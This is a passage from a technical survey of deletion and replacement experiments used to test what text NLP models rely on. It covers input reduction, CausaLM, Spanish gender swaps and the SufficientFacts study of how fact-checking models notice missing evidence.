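Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a model to be uncertain about nonsense. They trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. This increased the average length of a reduced SQuAD question from 2.3 words to 5.0 without lowering accuracy on normal questions.

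Their models predated the Transformer, but better-trained models behaved similarly. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the procedure with two early Transformer models, BERT and XLNet. SQuAD questions averaging 11.5 words still shrank to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet. In 85% of cases, BERT's confidence was higher on the reduced question than on the original. The most common reduced question was an empty string (40% of them), which suggests that the passage alone often determined the answer.

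Longpre and colleagues doubt that overconfidence or the quirks of one dataset fully explain how models respond to reduced questions. Models trained on one dataset did fairly well on questions reduced using a model trained on another. On average, the reduced questions closed 47% of the gap in performance between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Training BERT to be less confident about reduced questions also lowered its scores on other datasets by an average of 2.7 points. The remaining words may therefore carry signals that are useful to models but that people can't interpret.

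Input reduction searches for words that can be removed without changing the model's prediction, so it finds more extreme cases than an experiment that chooses one phrase in advance. Its results still show why deletion experiments need human judgments as well as the model's output.

### Inputs unlike the training data

"Did" is not a question anyone would write, and the models had learned from normal questions. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the model's training data. Deleting an optional constituent changes a text much less than input reduction does, but Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that some of their shortened texts may still be out-of-distribution for their models.

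The usual worry about deleting words is that nobody can tell whether a model's accuracy fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues think this argument is incomplete. For one particular trained model, they say, removing the words clearly caused the output to change. They object instead that on strange inputs the output partly reflects accidents of training, such as the model's random initial weights, whereas people expect the test to show what the model learned from its data.

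An imaginary BERT model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative illustrates the difficulty of removing text. A researcher "removes" the word by replacing it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The model's training for this task never included a lone mask token, so its output for that token depends largely on its initial weights and training settings. Every importance score in the experiment uses this arbitrary output as its baseline.

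Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text, using each to remove the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, training ten copies of each model for each of two tasks. Because the missing words were the same, they attributed differences in accuracy to the method of removal. Attention masking and the mask token did best. Outright deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than attention masking, and setting the words' vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points less accurate than using the mask token. So deletion lowers accuracy beyond the effect of losing the words themselves, although these tests removed far more than one phrase and ignored grammar.

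Their remedy was to add to the training data a copy of each example with the same label but most of its words removed. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on shortened texts rose by as much as 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

Retraining the model on shortened texts can undermine tests of evidence sufficiency. If a training example keeps the label "supports" after losing the words that supported the claim, the model learns to ignore missing evidence, which is the error the tests are meant to detect. The shortened examples would therefore need new labels. Even with new labels, the results would apply to the retrained model, and a researcher studying the original would still have to test it on unfamiliar inputs.

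### Deleting against replacing

Another way to keep a text normal is to replace words instead of just deleting them. Atanasova and colleagues considered doing this, for instance by replacing names with pronouns, but decided against it. They argued that the new word might itself affect the prediction, so the experiment could not support a direct causal conclusion. If "social studies teacher" becomes "chemistry teacher", a change in the model's answer could come from removing "social studies" or from adding "chemistry".

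The argument holds for replacement but understates the problems with deletion. Deleting a phrase adds no new claim if the phrase passes the checks on meaning, but it changes the sentence's length, its word positions and sometimes how natural it sounds. Replacing the phrase to give "a very popular teacher" avoids these three problems, but it adds the fact that she was popular, which has no bearing on what she taught. Whether the new fact or the shorter sentence is the greater risk depends on the model and needs to be tested experimentally.

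Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, compared the two operations directly. The replacement method they tested asks BERT which words could fill the gap, runs the classifier with each candidate, and averages the results. If $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability BERT gives to candidate $w$, the average output is

$$\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w).$$

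This takes the place of $f(x')$ in the effect formula. (Pham and colleagues convert probabilities to log-odds before subtracting.)

Averaging a classifier's outputs over BERT's replacements for a word fails when the word is easy to guess. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The average is therefore almost entirely the classifier's output for the original sentence, and the measured effect is close to zero however much the classifier depends on "hot". Pham and colleagues confirmed this by randomising the classifier's final weights three times; the score for "hot" stayed near zero. Deletion removes even a predictable word, although the model may still infer it from the rest of the sentence.

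Pham and colleagues also found that earlier evidence for replacement came from a biased test. Researchers usually check an importance ranking by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. Each ranking did better when the test removed words by the method the ranking was based on, whether deletion or BERT replacement. A fairer test also removes the top-ranked words from the training data and trains a new classifier, which should do worse if the ranking found the words that matter. With 10% of the words deleted, the new classifiers scored 74.6% for the deletion ranking and 76.2% for the replacement ranking, a small advantage for deletion. None of the other comparisons using this test showed a significant difference.

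Replacement looked better when many words had to be removed. Pham and colleagues also tested LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance from copies of a text with about half the words missing. Filling the gaps with BERT's top suggestions improved LIME's results in the retraining tests, but not its agreement with the words people had highlighted.

Basu and Chakraborty's results with newer models show that the choice between deleting words and replacing them can reverse a conclusion. They repeated their deletion test but filled the gaps with words from other texts. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top-ranked words beat 86% of random sets under deletion but only 43% under replacement. On long film reviews, the figures were 71% under deletion and 92% under replacement, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves very little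 normal text. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence task, both methods gave about 77%. In five of 28 comparisons, switching methods moved the result across their threshold for positive evidence.

Deletion is a reasonable default for a single short phrase, although it has confounds. Testing a neutral replacement such as "very popular" as well takes little extra work. If both edits change the model's answer in the same way, neither the shorter length nor the added words are likely to be the cause. Both edits also reduce overlap with the claim, which needs a separate control.

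### Swapping gender and number in Spanish

In the text itself, grammatical properties such as gender and number can only be replaced with another value. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that changes these properties in real Spanish sentences. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" means "The talented programmer wrote the code", with a male programmer. Making the programmer female gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". Three words change, because the article and adjective have to agree with the noun. The second "el" stays the same because it belongs to "código".

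The program works through the sentence's dependency tree:

1. It finds a noun and makes a copy of the sentence. For gender, it accepts only nouns for people and other animate beings.
2. It changes the noun to the other gender or number.
3. It changes the articles and adjectives attached to the noun to match, and the verb if the noun is its subject.
4. It moves on to the next noun and starts again from the original sentence.

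A native speaker checked 100 of the edited sentences and judged 73 correct (76% for gender and 70% for number). Roughly a quarter of the pairs therefore contain errors that could affect the results.

Amini and colleagues justify the method with a causal graph. In simplified form, with arrows running from causes to effects, it looks like this:

```
intended meaning ──► gender of the noun ─────┐
       │                     ▲               │
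       ├───────────► noun's base form ───────┼──► words ──► vectors
       │                                     │
       └───────────► rest of the sentence ───┘
```

The intended meaning influences both the noun's gender and the rest of the sentence, so comparing the average vector of masculine nouns with that of feminine nouns would mix the effect of gender with that of subject matter. The intervention sets the gender directly, which cuts the arrows leading into it, and leaves the noun's base form and the rest of the sentence unchanged. The average effect follows from the earlier formula for pairs of texts, subtracting the vector for the feminine version from the vector for the masculine one. The result is a vector that describes the size and direction of gender's effect on the representation.

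The paired estimates for BERT were very similar in two collections of Spanish text. Estimates from simply comparing averages varied more between the collections, as one would expect if they partly reflected subject matter. Amini and colleagues also used the average shift to predict individual cases. They hid a word and compared the probabilities RoBERTa assigned to possible words before and after they changed a noun's gender. For hidden articles, the two sets of probabilities differed by an average of 4.85 on their scale. Adding the paired shift to the original vector reduced the difference to 0.67, and the unpaired shift reduced it to 1.09. For grammatical number, the unpaired shift did slightly better.

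Ordinary probes that predicted a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence were more than 90% accurate on the original texts, but only about 60% accurate on data that included the edited sentences, where guessing would give 50%. The probes had apparently relied on clues in the surrounding text, which the edits left in place while changing the noun's gender.

The program repairs only agreement. It changes the Spanish for "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" to the Spanish for "The man gave birth to 6 babies", which is grammatical but very unusual. This separates gender from its normal context, as intended, but also creates the kind of strange input that Hase and colleagues warn about. Some changes are impossible. For example, "puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so there is no feminine version to compare it with. Inanimate nouns therefore violate positivity, the requirement in causal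 inference that every case could have received either value.

### Retraining a model to forget adjectives

Feder and colleagues avoid editing the text by training a second model intended not to use the property being studied. In their example, a classifier rates news articles as positive or negative, and the researcher wants to know how much its ratings depend on adjectives. Writers may choose different adjectives for different politicians, so articles with many positive adjectives could also differ in whom they discuss. Rewriting every article by hand would be expensive, and in 2021 text generators could not reliably change one property while preserving the rest.

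Their method, CausaLM, adds a stage to BERT's training. BERT continues to practise its original tasks, which are guessing hidden words and judging whether two passages belong together. At the same time, a small classifier tries to tell whether each hidden word was an adjective, and BERT learns to produce vectors that make this classifier fail. A further task protects information that should survive, in this case the parts of speech of all other words. The total loss, which training tries to reduce, is

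$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly BERT tries to forget. The minus sign rewards BERT when the adjective classifier makes mistakes, while the classifier itself still learns to make as few as possible. Feder and colleagues then train one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and another on the forgetful version. The estimated effect of adjectives is the average absolute difference between their predictions.

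Feder and colleagues checked CausaLM's estimate against a true value, which they obtained by deleting every adjective from a collection of product and film reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". Deletion changed the original classifier's predictions by 0.397, and CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. Comparing reviews that had more adjectives with those that had fewer gave 0.01. When they selected the reviews so that adjectives were correlated with positive ratings, the effect measured by deletion rose to 0.634 and CausaLM's estimate to 0.603.

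The close match supports CausaLM only to the extent that deletion is a good standard for comparison. Feder and colleagues hoped that removing adjectives would leave the reviews grammatical but acknowledged that it sometimes might not. For instance, "The table is lovely" becomes "The table is". Removing adjectives also shortened the reviews, and the experiment had no control for length.

Gender and race provided a cleaner test, because Feder and colleagues built sentences from templates and could swap names and pronouns exactly. When gender was unrelated to the right answer in the data, the swaps changed a mood classifier's predictions by 0.086. CausaLM estimated 0.125. Iterative nullspace projection, the technique behind amnesic probing, gave 0.313, possibly because it doesn't protect related information. For race, the swaps gave 0.014, CausaLM 0.046 and nullspace projection 0.591.

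CausaLM is most useful for properties that nobody can delete from a text, such as the topic of a review. The true effects of these properties are unknown, but the estimates followed a sensible pattern. Making the model forget a topic typical of book reviews changed its predictions most for book reviews (0.131) and least for electronics reviews (0.034).

CausaLM compares two classifiers trained on two versions of BERT, whereas deletion tests the same classifier twice. Separately trained classifiers differ somewhat by chance, and these differences don't cancel out when their absolute values are averaged. CausaLM can therefore show a small effect where there is none, which may partly explain why its estimate for race was more than three times the true value.

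## Deleting phrases from the evidence given to fact-checking models

To compare models with people, Atanasova and colleagues used a program to shorten the evidence for claims, and asked annotators whether the remaining text was enough to settle each claim. The 3,000 shortened texts and their human labels form a test collection called SufficientFacts.

### Sentences and seven kinds of phrase

The program deletes either a whole sentence or one of seven kinds of phrase. The table shows each kind of deletion in an example from FEVER, with some wording shortened. Square brackets mark the deleted words.

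| Kind | Evidence | Claim | Still settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The Endless River is a studio album by Pink Floyd. [Pink Floyd were founded in 1965.] | The Endless River is by a band formed in 1967 | No |
| Prepositional phrase | It was discovered [in 1935] by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster | Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005 | No |
| Noun modifier | Vedam is a 2010 Indian [drama] film | Vedam is a drama film | No |
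| Adjective modifier | Colombiana is a [French] action film from 1st October 2011 | Colombiana came out on 1st October 2001 | Yes |
| Adverb modifier | Richard Rutowski and others [heavily] revised the screenplay | Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay | No |
| Number modifier | Diveroli was sentenced to [four] years in federal prison | Diveroli was sentenced to federal prison | Yes |
| Date modifier | Colombiana is a French action film from 1st October [2011] | Colombiana came out on 1st October 2001 | No |
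| Subordinate clause | North Vietnam was a state in Southeast Asia [which existed from 1945 to 1976] | North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978 | No |

The program finds nouns, adjectives, adverbs and numbers with the spaCy software library's part-of-speech tagger, which labels 97.2% of words correctly. A parser then builds the sentence's syntax tree, and the program considers deleting only those words that modify another part of the sentence. It finds prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses by their labels in the tree. For dates, it searches for two patterns common in Wikipedia, "October 1, 2011" and "1 October 2011". It deletes the day, the year, the day and month, or the day and year, so the remainder still reads as a date.

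Atanasova and colleagues say the prepositional phrases they delete are attached directly to the sentence, outside the verb phrase. That rule would prevent the deletion of "in the kitchen" from "She put it in the kitchen", where the verb requires the phrase. But in the usual analysis, both prepositional phrases in their uranium example are inside the verb phrase, so the program may have been less strict than the description.

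The description also mentions no check for negation or for words like "every", which can make a shortened sentence stronger than the original. A case in SufficientFacts can only be labeled with the original verdict or "not enough information", so neither label would be right if a deletion turned supporting evidence into refuting evidence.

Pronouns in the evidence are less of a problem because each sentence comes with the title of its Wikipedia page. A reader can therefore tell that the "It" in "It was discovered" refers to uranium-235.

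### Models, claims and annotators

The models were BERT and two of its descendants. RoBERTa has the same design with better training settings, and ALBERT is a smaller variant that also learns to judge whether sentences follow on from each other. Atanasova and colleagues trained all three on each of three collections of claims:

- FEVER's claims come from people who rewrote Wikipedia sentences. For 87% of them, one sentence of evidence is enough.
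- VitaminC uses edits to Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other refutes, or that lack support because the edit added or removed a fact.
- HoVer's claims require two to four sentences from different articles. It has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", and the second covers both refuted claims and claims without enough evidence.

A HoVer model therefore can't label evidence as missing. When its answer changes to "not supported" after a deletion, the experiment counts this as detecting the missing evidence, but the model might equally be treating the claim as false.

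The models received the evidence that the original annotators had chosen, so they did not have to search for it. Atanasova and colleagues kept only test claims that all three models had judged correctly on the full evidence. After the deletions, they sorted the cases according to whether all models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, all treated it as insufficient, or the models disagreed. From each group in each of the three collections, they took 200 cases of phrase deletion, for a total of 1,800. They did the same for sentence deletion in FEVER and HoVer, for a total of 1,200, but not in VitaminC, where the evidence is a single sentence.

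Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each case, and the majority decided the label. The workers had first completed training and a nine-question qualification test. Their agreement was 0.81 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The original annotators of FEVER and HoVer reached 0.68 and 0.63 on the related task of judging claims. Even so, one of the main difficulties in the qualification test was that people relied on common knowledge and assumptions, which is also one of the mistakes the experiment looks for in models.

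### Where models and annotators disagreed

The counts below come from adding up the results for the separate collections.

| After the deletion | Phrases: annotators judged the evidence insufficient | Sentences: annotators judged the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three models treated it as sufficient | 155 of 600 (26%) | 275 of 400 (69%) |
| All three models treated it as insufficient | 599 of 600 (99.8%) | 373 of 400 (93%) |
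| The models disagreed | 494 of 600 (82%) | 329 of 400 (82%) |

When all three models no longer gave a verdict after a deletion, the remaining evidence was almost always insufficient. Their agreement that the evidence was still sufficient was much less reliable, particularly when a whole sentence had been deleted. Disagreement among the models was a fairly good sign that something important was missing.

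Sentence deletions in HoVer were the hardest. Of the 200 cases in which all three models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, annotators judged it insufficient in 156. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble combining facts from several sentences. Part of the difference between phrases and sentences is probably due to how HoVer's evidence was selected. It contains only sentences chosen because the claim needed them, so losing one nearly always matters, whereas many phrases within a sentence are irrelevant to the claim.

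Evidence can also remain sufficient because the deleted information appears elsewhere. Such repetition explained 16 of the 552 cases in which annotators considered the evidence sufficient after a phrase was deleted, and 67 of the 223 such cases for sentences. It is therefore a minor problem for phrase deletions in these collections, where the evidence is short, but it could be a serious one in longer documents.

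Detection also depended on the kind of phrase deleted. Atanasova and colleagues report that the models detected 63% of important gaps left by deleting dates but only 21% of those left by deleting adverbs. Gaps left by numbers were the second easiest to detect, and those left by subordinate clauses the second hardest. Adverbs may be hard because the evidence often still nearly matches the claim without them. For example, evidence that Rutowski revised a screenplay nearly supports the claim that he heavily revised it. If a year is deleted, the evidence has nothing to compare with the year in the claim.

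ALBERT detected the most gaps in the evidence and BERT the fewest. But when the annotators considered the evidence sufficient, ALBERT changed its verdict unnecessarily most often and BERT least often. ALBERT's advantage may therefore come partly from predicting "not enough information" more often, and only partly from better identifying when that answer is right.

### Why the percentages are not error rates

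It would be natural to read the 26% in the table as the rate at which models overlook missing phrases, but the experiment did not measure that rate. Let $M$ be the event that all three models treat the shortened evidence as sufficient, and $H$ the event that the annotators judge it insufficient. The table estimates $P(H \mid M)$, the probability that the models are wrong given that they agree the evidence is sufficient. The rate at which all three overlook a gap is

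$$P(M \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(H)}.$$

This depends on $P(M)$, the proportion of cases in which all three models treat the shortened evidence as sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues fixed it at one third by taking equal numbers of cases from each group.

Everything in the table is compatible with very different rates of shared error, as two made-up examples show. Suppose that, of 10,000 phrase deletions, all three models classify the remaining evidence as sufficient in 8,000 cases, all classify it as insufficient in 1,000, and they disagree in the other 1,000. With the percentages from the table, about 3,890 deletions would remove something necessary, and all three models would miss 2,070 of them, or 53%. If the three groups had 2,000, 4,000 and 4,000 cases instead, all three models would miss only 7% of the deletions that removed something necessary.

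The figures of 21% for adverbs and 63% for dates have the same weakness. The ranking of the phrase types is more reliable than the percentages because the same selection rule applied to every type, although the mix of types may differ between the collections.

Requiring all three models to be right before the deletion may also have skewed the sample toward claims for which deletions make no difference, because models tend to be right about claims they can judge without the evidence. There is a good reason for the requirement, since a wrong answer that stays wrong after a deletion is hard to interpret.

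### Why a verdict can survive a deletion

A model that gives the same verdict after a necessary phrase is deleted from the evidence may be relying on patterns in the wording of claims, facts learned in training, or clues in the remaining evidence.

Atanasova and colleagues tested the first two possibilities by giving the models each claim with no evidence. On HoVer, BERT still predicted "supported" for 36% of the cases in SufficientFacts, RoBERTa for 23% and ALBERT for 14%. On FEVER and VitaminC, the models gave a verdict without evidence in fewer than 4% of cases. So the claim alone can explain some of the failures on HoVer, but apparently few on the other two datasets.

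That conclusion assumes that a model treats missing evidence the same way as incomplete evidence. An empty evidence field is an obvious cue to answer "not enough information", but the model might fill a small gap from memory when the rest of the passage is present.

Experiments on larger language models suggest that this can happen. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied question answering with retrieved passages. They call a context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

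In one comparison, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions without passages and only 18.6% with them. The figure fell from 84.1% to 52% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Much of the drop is desirable, since many passages contained the answer. But when the passages did not provide enough information, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

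They also gave correct answers to 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues looked through these cases and found several explanations:

- Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance of being right.
- Some passages contained part of a chain of facts, and the model supplied the rest. For example, a passage listed the actresses in a film but not their roles in the television series that the question asked about.
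- Some questions were ambiguous, and the model happened to choose the intended meaning.
- Some cases were mistakes by the model that had rated the contexts. This was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

Models also answered correctly in many cases even after the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without a passage. Testing a model on the claim alone would miss these cases, because the model needs both its memory and the incomplete passage.

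A fact-checking model can also rely on the words that the claim and the evidence share. In SufficientFacts, the cases in which the original models detected a gap in the evidence tended to have less overlap. After further training, the average overlap among detected cases rose from 61% to 68% on HoVer and from 63% to 65% on FEVER. This fits the idea that the original models had treated shared words as support, but it is only a correlation.

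### Training on deleted evidence

Atanasova and colleagues also used deletions to produce new training examples. No one had to label these by hand. They relied on tri-training, in which each of three models learns from examples that the other two agree on. For BERT, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take a training claim that its evidence supports or refutes.
2. Delete a sentence or phrase from the evidence.
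3. Run RoBERTa and ALBERT on the result. If both treat it as insufficient, keep it with the label "not enough information" ("not supported" for HoVer). Otherwise discard it.
4. From the same Wikipedia page, find the sentence that shares the most words with the claim. Add it to the full evidence and keep the original verdict.
5. Use that extra sentence by itself as another example of insufficient evidence.

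The extra sentence is meant to teach the model that shared words are not enough. The labels in step 3 are plausible because when all three models judged evidence insufficient, annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. However, this procedure requires only two models to agree. The filter also discards any gap that either of the other models overlooks, so the gaps that all three models overlook, which most need correction, never enter the training data.

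Atanasova and colleagues tried two ways of using the new examples. The simpler one adds them to the training data. The other adds a contrastive loss, which pushes the model's representation of the original evidence towards that of the version with the extra sentence and away from those of the insufficient versions. If $e$, $e^+$ and $e^-_k$ are these representations, the loss is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(e, e^+)\big) - \sum_k \log \sigma\big(1 - s(e, e^-_k)\big),$$

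where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors minus a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. (The published formula lacks the minus signs, without which minimising it would have the opposite effect.) The model minimises this together with its ordinary loss for predicting verdicts.

Adding the examples to the training data usually worked better. The table gives macro F1 scores, averaged over three training runs. For each verdict, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that verdict that are correct with the share of cases with that verdict that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the possible verdicts.

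| Collection and model | SufficientFacts, before → after | Ordinary test claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, BERT | 59.5 → 67.2 | 87.2 → 87.9 |
| FEVER, RoBERTa | 59.1 → 69.6 | 88.7 → 89.2 |
| FEVER, ALBERT | 63.0 → 68.6 | 86.7 → 87.3 |
| HoVer, BERT | 58.2 → 75.0 | 80.8 → 81.9 |
| HoVer, RoBERTa | 64.8 → 77.1 | 83.4 → 83.7 |
| HoVer, ALBERT | 66.3 → 76.1 | 76.9 → 79.4 |
| VitaminC, BERT | 58.5 → 72.9 | 82.3 → 83.6 |
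| VitaminC, RoBERTa | 69.1 → 75.8 | 85.0 → 85.7 |
| VitaminC, ALBERT | 66.6 → 75.1 | 83.4 → 83.8 |

The largest gains for a single model are 16.8 points on SufficientFacts and 2.6 on ordinary claims, though the paper's abstract gives 17.8 and 2.6, and its main text 17.2 and 3.6. The share of cases in which the models predicted a verdict from the claim alone fell below 1% in every collection. Some errors remained after training. For example, RoBERTa still predicted "refuted" for the claim "The Times is a website" with no evidence.

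Part of the improvement on SufficientFacts could come from how the collection was built. Many of its cases are there because the original models got them wrong or disagreed about them. Any newly trained models would probably make somewhat different mistakes, and so do a little better on those cases. This can't explain the gains on ordinary claims, which are small but appear in every row. We can't tell from the scores how much the deletions contributed, because the models learned from the extra sentences at the same time.

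Atanasova and colleagues also replaced the evidence with evidence for a different claim that shared many words with the claim being checked. Most models improved on this test with the extra training. RoBERTa on HoVer classified 78.6% of the replacements as insufficient before the extra training and 99.7% after training with the contrastive loss. But ALBERT on VitaminC fell from 80.7% to 75.7% when the new examples were added to its training data, so training on one kind of insufficient evidence doesn't always help a model detect another.

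### How examples of insufficient evidence are made

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) investigated this last problem in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. Teaching a model to answer "not enough information" requires examples with insufficient evidence. The evidence in these examples can be a fixed placeholder stating that there is no evidence, a passage about something else, or a passage on the right subject that doesn't settle the claim. Qiu and colleagues trained models that differed only in this choice, using SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and research abstracts.

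Models trained with placeholders got an F1 score of 1.000 for "not enough information" when the test also used placeholders. When the test used related but insufficient passages, the score was 0.000, meaning the models never gave the right answer. This happened with three BERT-style models, in five training runs of each. Models trained on unrelated passages did only a little better. They gave the right answer for 22% of 54 related passages that people had confirmed were insufficient, and most of their wrong answers were "supported". Training on a mixture of all the kinds of insufficient evidence raised the share of right answers to 92%.

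Qwen2.5-7B, a larger open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same weakness after training with placeholders. With no special training, it recognised 96% of the 54 passages as insufficient, partly because it gave that answer too often. Training with placeholders reduced this to 1%. After training with the mixture, the model recognised 86% and no longer overused the answer.

In a small test on HoVer, Qiu and colleagues also removed one necessary fact from a chain, which is close to deleting a sentence. The model trained with placeholders again scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on the incomplete chains.

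Given these results, a model that keeps its verdict after a phrase is deleted may be relying on something other than the phrase, or it may have learned to answer "not enough information" only when the evidence is empty or irrelevant. To distinguish these, a researcher can look at the probabilities as well as the verdict. In the made-up Diveroli example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 in the probability of "supports" would leave the verdict unchanged but show that the phrase had an effect. The results also make the check with the claim alone less informative, since a model can learn to detect an empty evidence field without learning to detect missing information in evidence that isn't empty.

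Labels for insufficient evidence need human checking no matter how people produce the examples. Qiu and colleagues had annotators review 250 related passages that were supposed to be insufficient, and 10.8% turned out to support the claim, refute it, or be unclear or unusable.

The proportion of insufficient cases also affects how to interpret scores on SufficientFacts. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) used the dataset to test models that predict whether an explanatory note on a social media post is helpful. Without further training, these models had F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.81 for recognising insufficient evidence. Versions trained on the task scored 0.84 to 0.91. But annotators labelled 2,225 of the 3,000 cases in SufficientFacts insufficient, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 74% of the time and find every insufficient case, for an F1 score of 0.85.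 If the paper's test cases had the same mix, the models without further training did worse than this program, and the best trained one did only moderately better.

### Larger language models

No one appears to have repeated the deletions for each type of phrase on recent large language models, so it is unknown whether missing adverbs are still harder for models to detect than missing dates. Several studies have removed larger pieces of evidence, using models from 2025 or earlier.

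The closest study is by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked a model for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in a row. If $a_0$ is the model's accuracy on the full evidence and $a_r$ is the share of claims for which it still gives the original correct verdict after $r$ rounds of deletion, then $a_r / a_0$ is the proportion of its accuracy that survives. This ratio should quickly approach zero for a model that depends on the evidence it cites. The table shows the results for FEVER.

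| Model | Accuracy on full evidence | Surviving after one deletion | Surviving after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary training on FEVER | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1, also trained on deleted evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

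Deng and colleagues conclude that the untrained models rely more on remembered knowledge than on the evidence, but the figures support this better for some models than for others. No annotators checked whether the remaining text was still sufficient, and FEVER's pages often contain several sentences that support the same claim, so a verdict that stays the same after the first deletion could be correct. Gemini and Qwen had dropped almost all their verdicts by the fourth deletion, as expected if they had been using the other sentences until those were deleted too. Llama and GPT-4o-mini had not, and memory is a likely explanation, since FEVER's claims are about facts from Wikipedia. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also reports that language models can settle many claims without evidence. But on scientific claims from SciFact, GPT-4o-mini retained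 less than 1% of its accuracy after four deletions.

The training data help explain the high survival rate after ordinary training. Deng and colleagues left out all claims labelled "not enough information", so this version of Llama was trained on no examples in which declining was the right answer. Their own training method pairs each claim with its full evidence and with a version that lacks the supporting sentences. They first had three language models look for additional supporting sentences, so that none would be left in by accident. The resulting model's verdicts almost never survived deletion. Accuracy on FEVER barely fell, but on a collection of claims about climate change, accuracy on the full evidence was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary training.

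Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *InteGround*, gave models only some of the facts needed to establish a statement and asked whether the statement followed. GPT-4o correctly answered no for 85% of the incomplete sets based on Wikipedia claims, but for only 34% of those based on elementary science. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered no for 97% and 68%. But it also rejected more than half of the complete sets for the Wikipedia claims, the same trade-off that appeared between ALBERT and BERT.

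The science results may understate how well the models do, because Cheng and colleagues removed facts at random and treated every incomplete set as insufficient. For example, deriving the statement that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer requires the fact that a hemisphere is a kind of place, but few people would notice if that fact were missing. The annotators of SufficientFacts, by contrast, could decide that a deletion had made no difference.

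Language models also overlook omissions when their task is to find them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight set-ups of models that check AI-written clinical notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at distinguishing clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. In the best set-up, the score for omissions was 0.69 if the fact had disappeared completely and 0.53 if the note still stated it elsewhere. In the second case, a model that raises no objection is not clearly wrong.

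In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) report the opposite mistake in their fact-checking system, which uses an open nine-billion-parameter model. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled. It had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model gave no verdict on 15 of these, and the system's automatic checks overruled its verdict on the other 18. In one case, the model correctly reasoned in writing that a claim about Labor Day was false, but gave the verdict "supported". The checks found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

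A researcher who deletes phrases from the input of such a system therefore needs to record the model's own answer as well as the system's. Pavlíček and colleagues also found that the same request sometimes received different verdicts on different runs. Running the system several times on the full evidence would show how often the verdict changes anyway, and only changes beyond that rate can be attributed to a deletion.

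## Deletion tests in question answering, classification and grammar

A fact-checking model can respond to a missing phrase by answering "not enough information". In other tasks, the right response depends on the task and on what was deleted. Suppose a story says that Alan goes to a park after work. If a researcher deletes that sentence, a model should no longer answer "the park" when asked where he goes, but deleting a remark about the weather should not change the answer. If a model scores how positive a review is, deleting "wonderful" should lower the score.

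### When the answer should change

Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about a text. They call a model semantically faithful if its answers follow from the meaning of the text. In simplified form, let $M(T, Q)$ be the model's answer to question $Q$ about text $T$, and let $T, Q \models A$ mean that the text supports $A$ as the answer. A faithful model satisfies

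$$M(T, Q) = A \quad \text{if and only if} \quad T, Q \models A.$$

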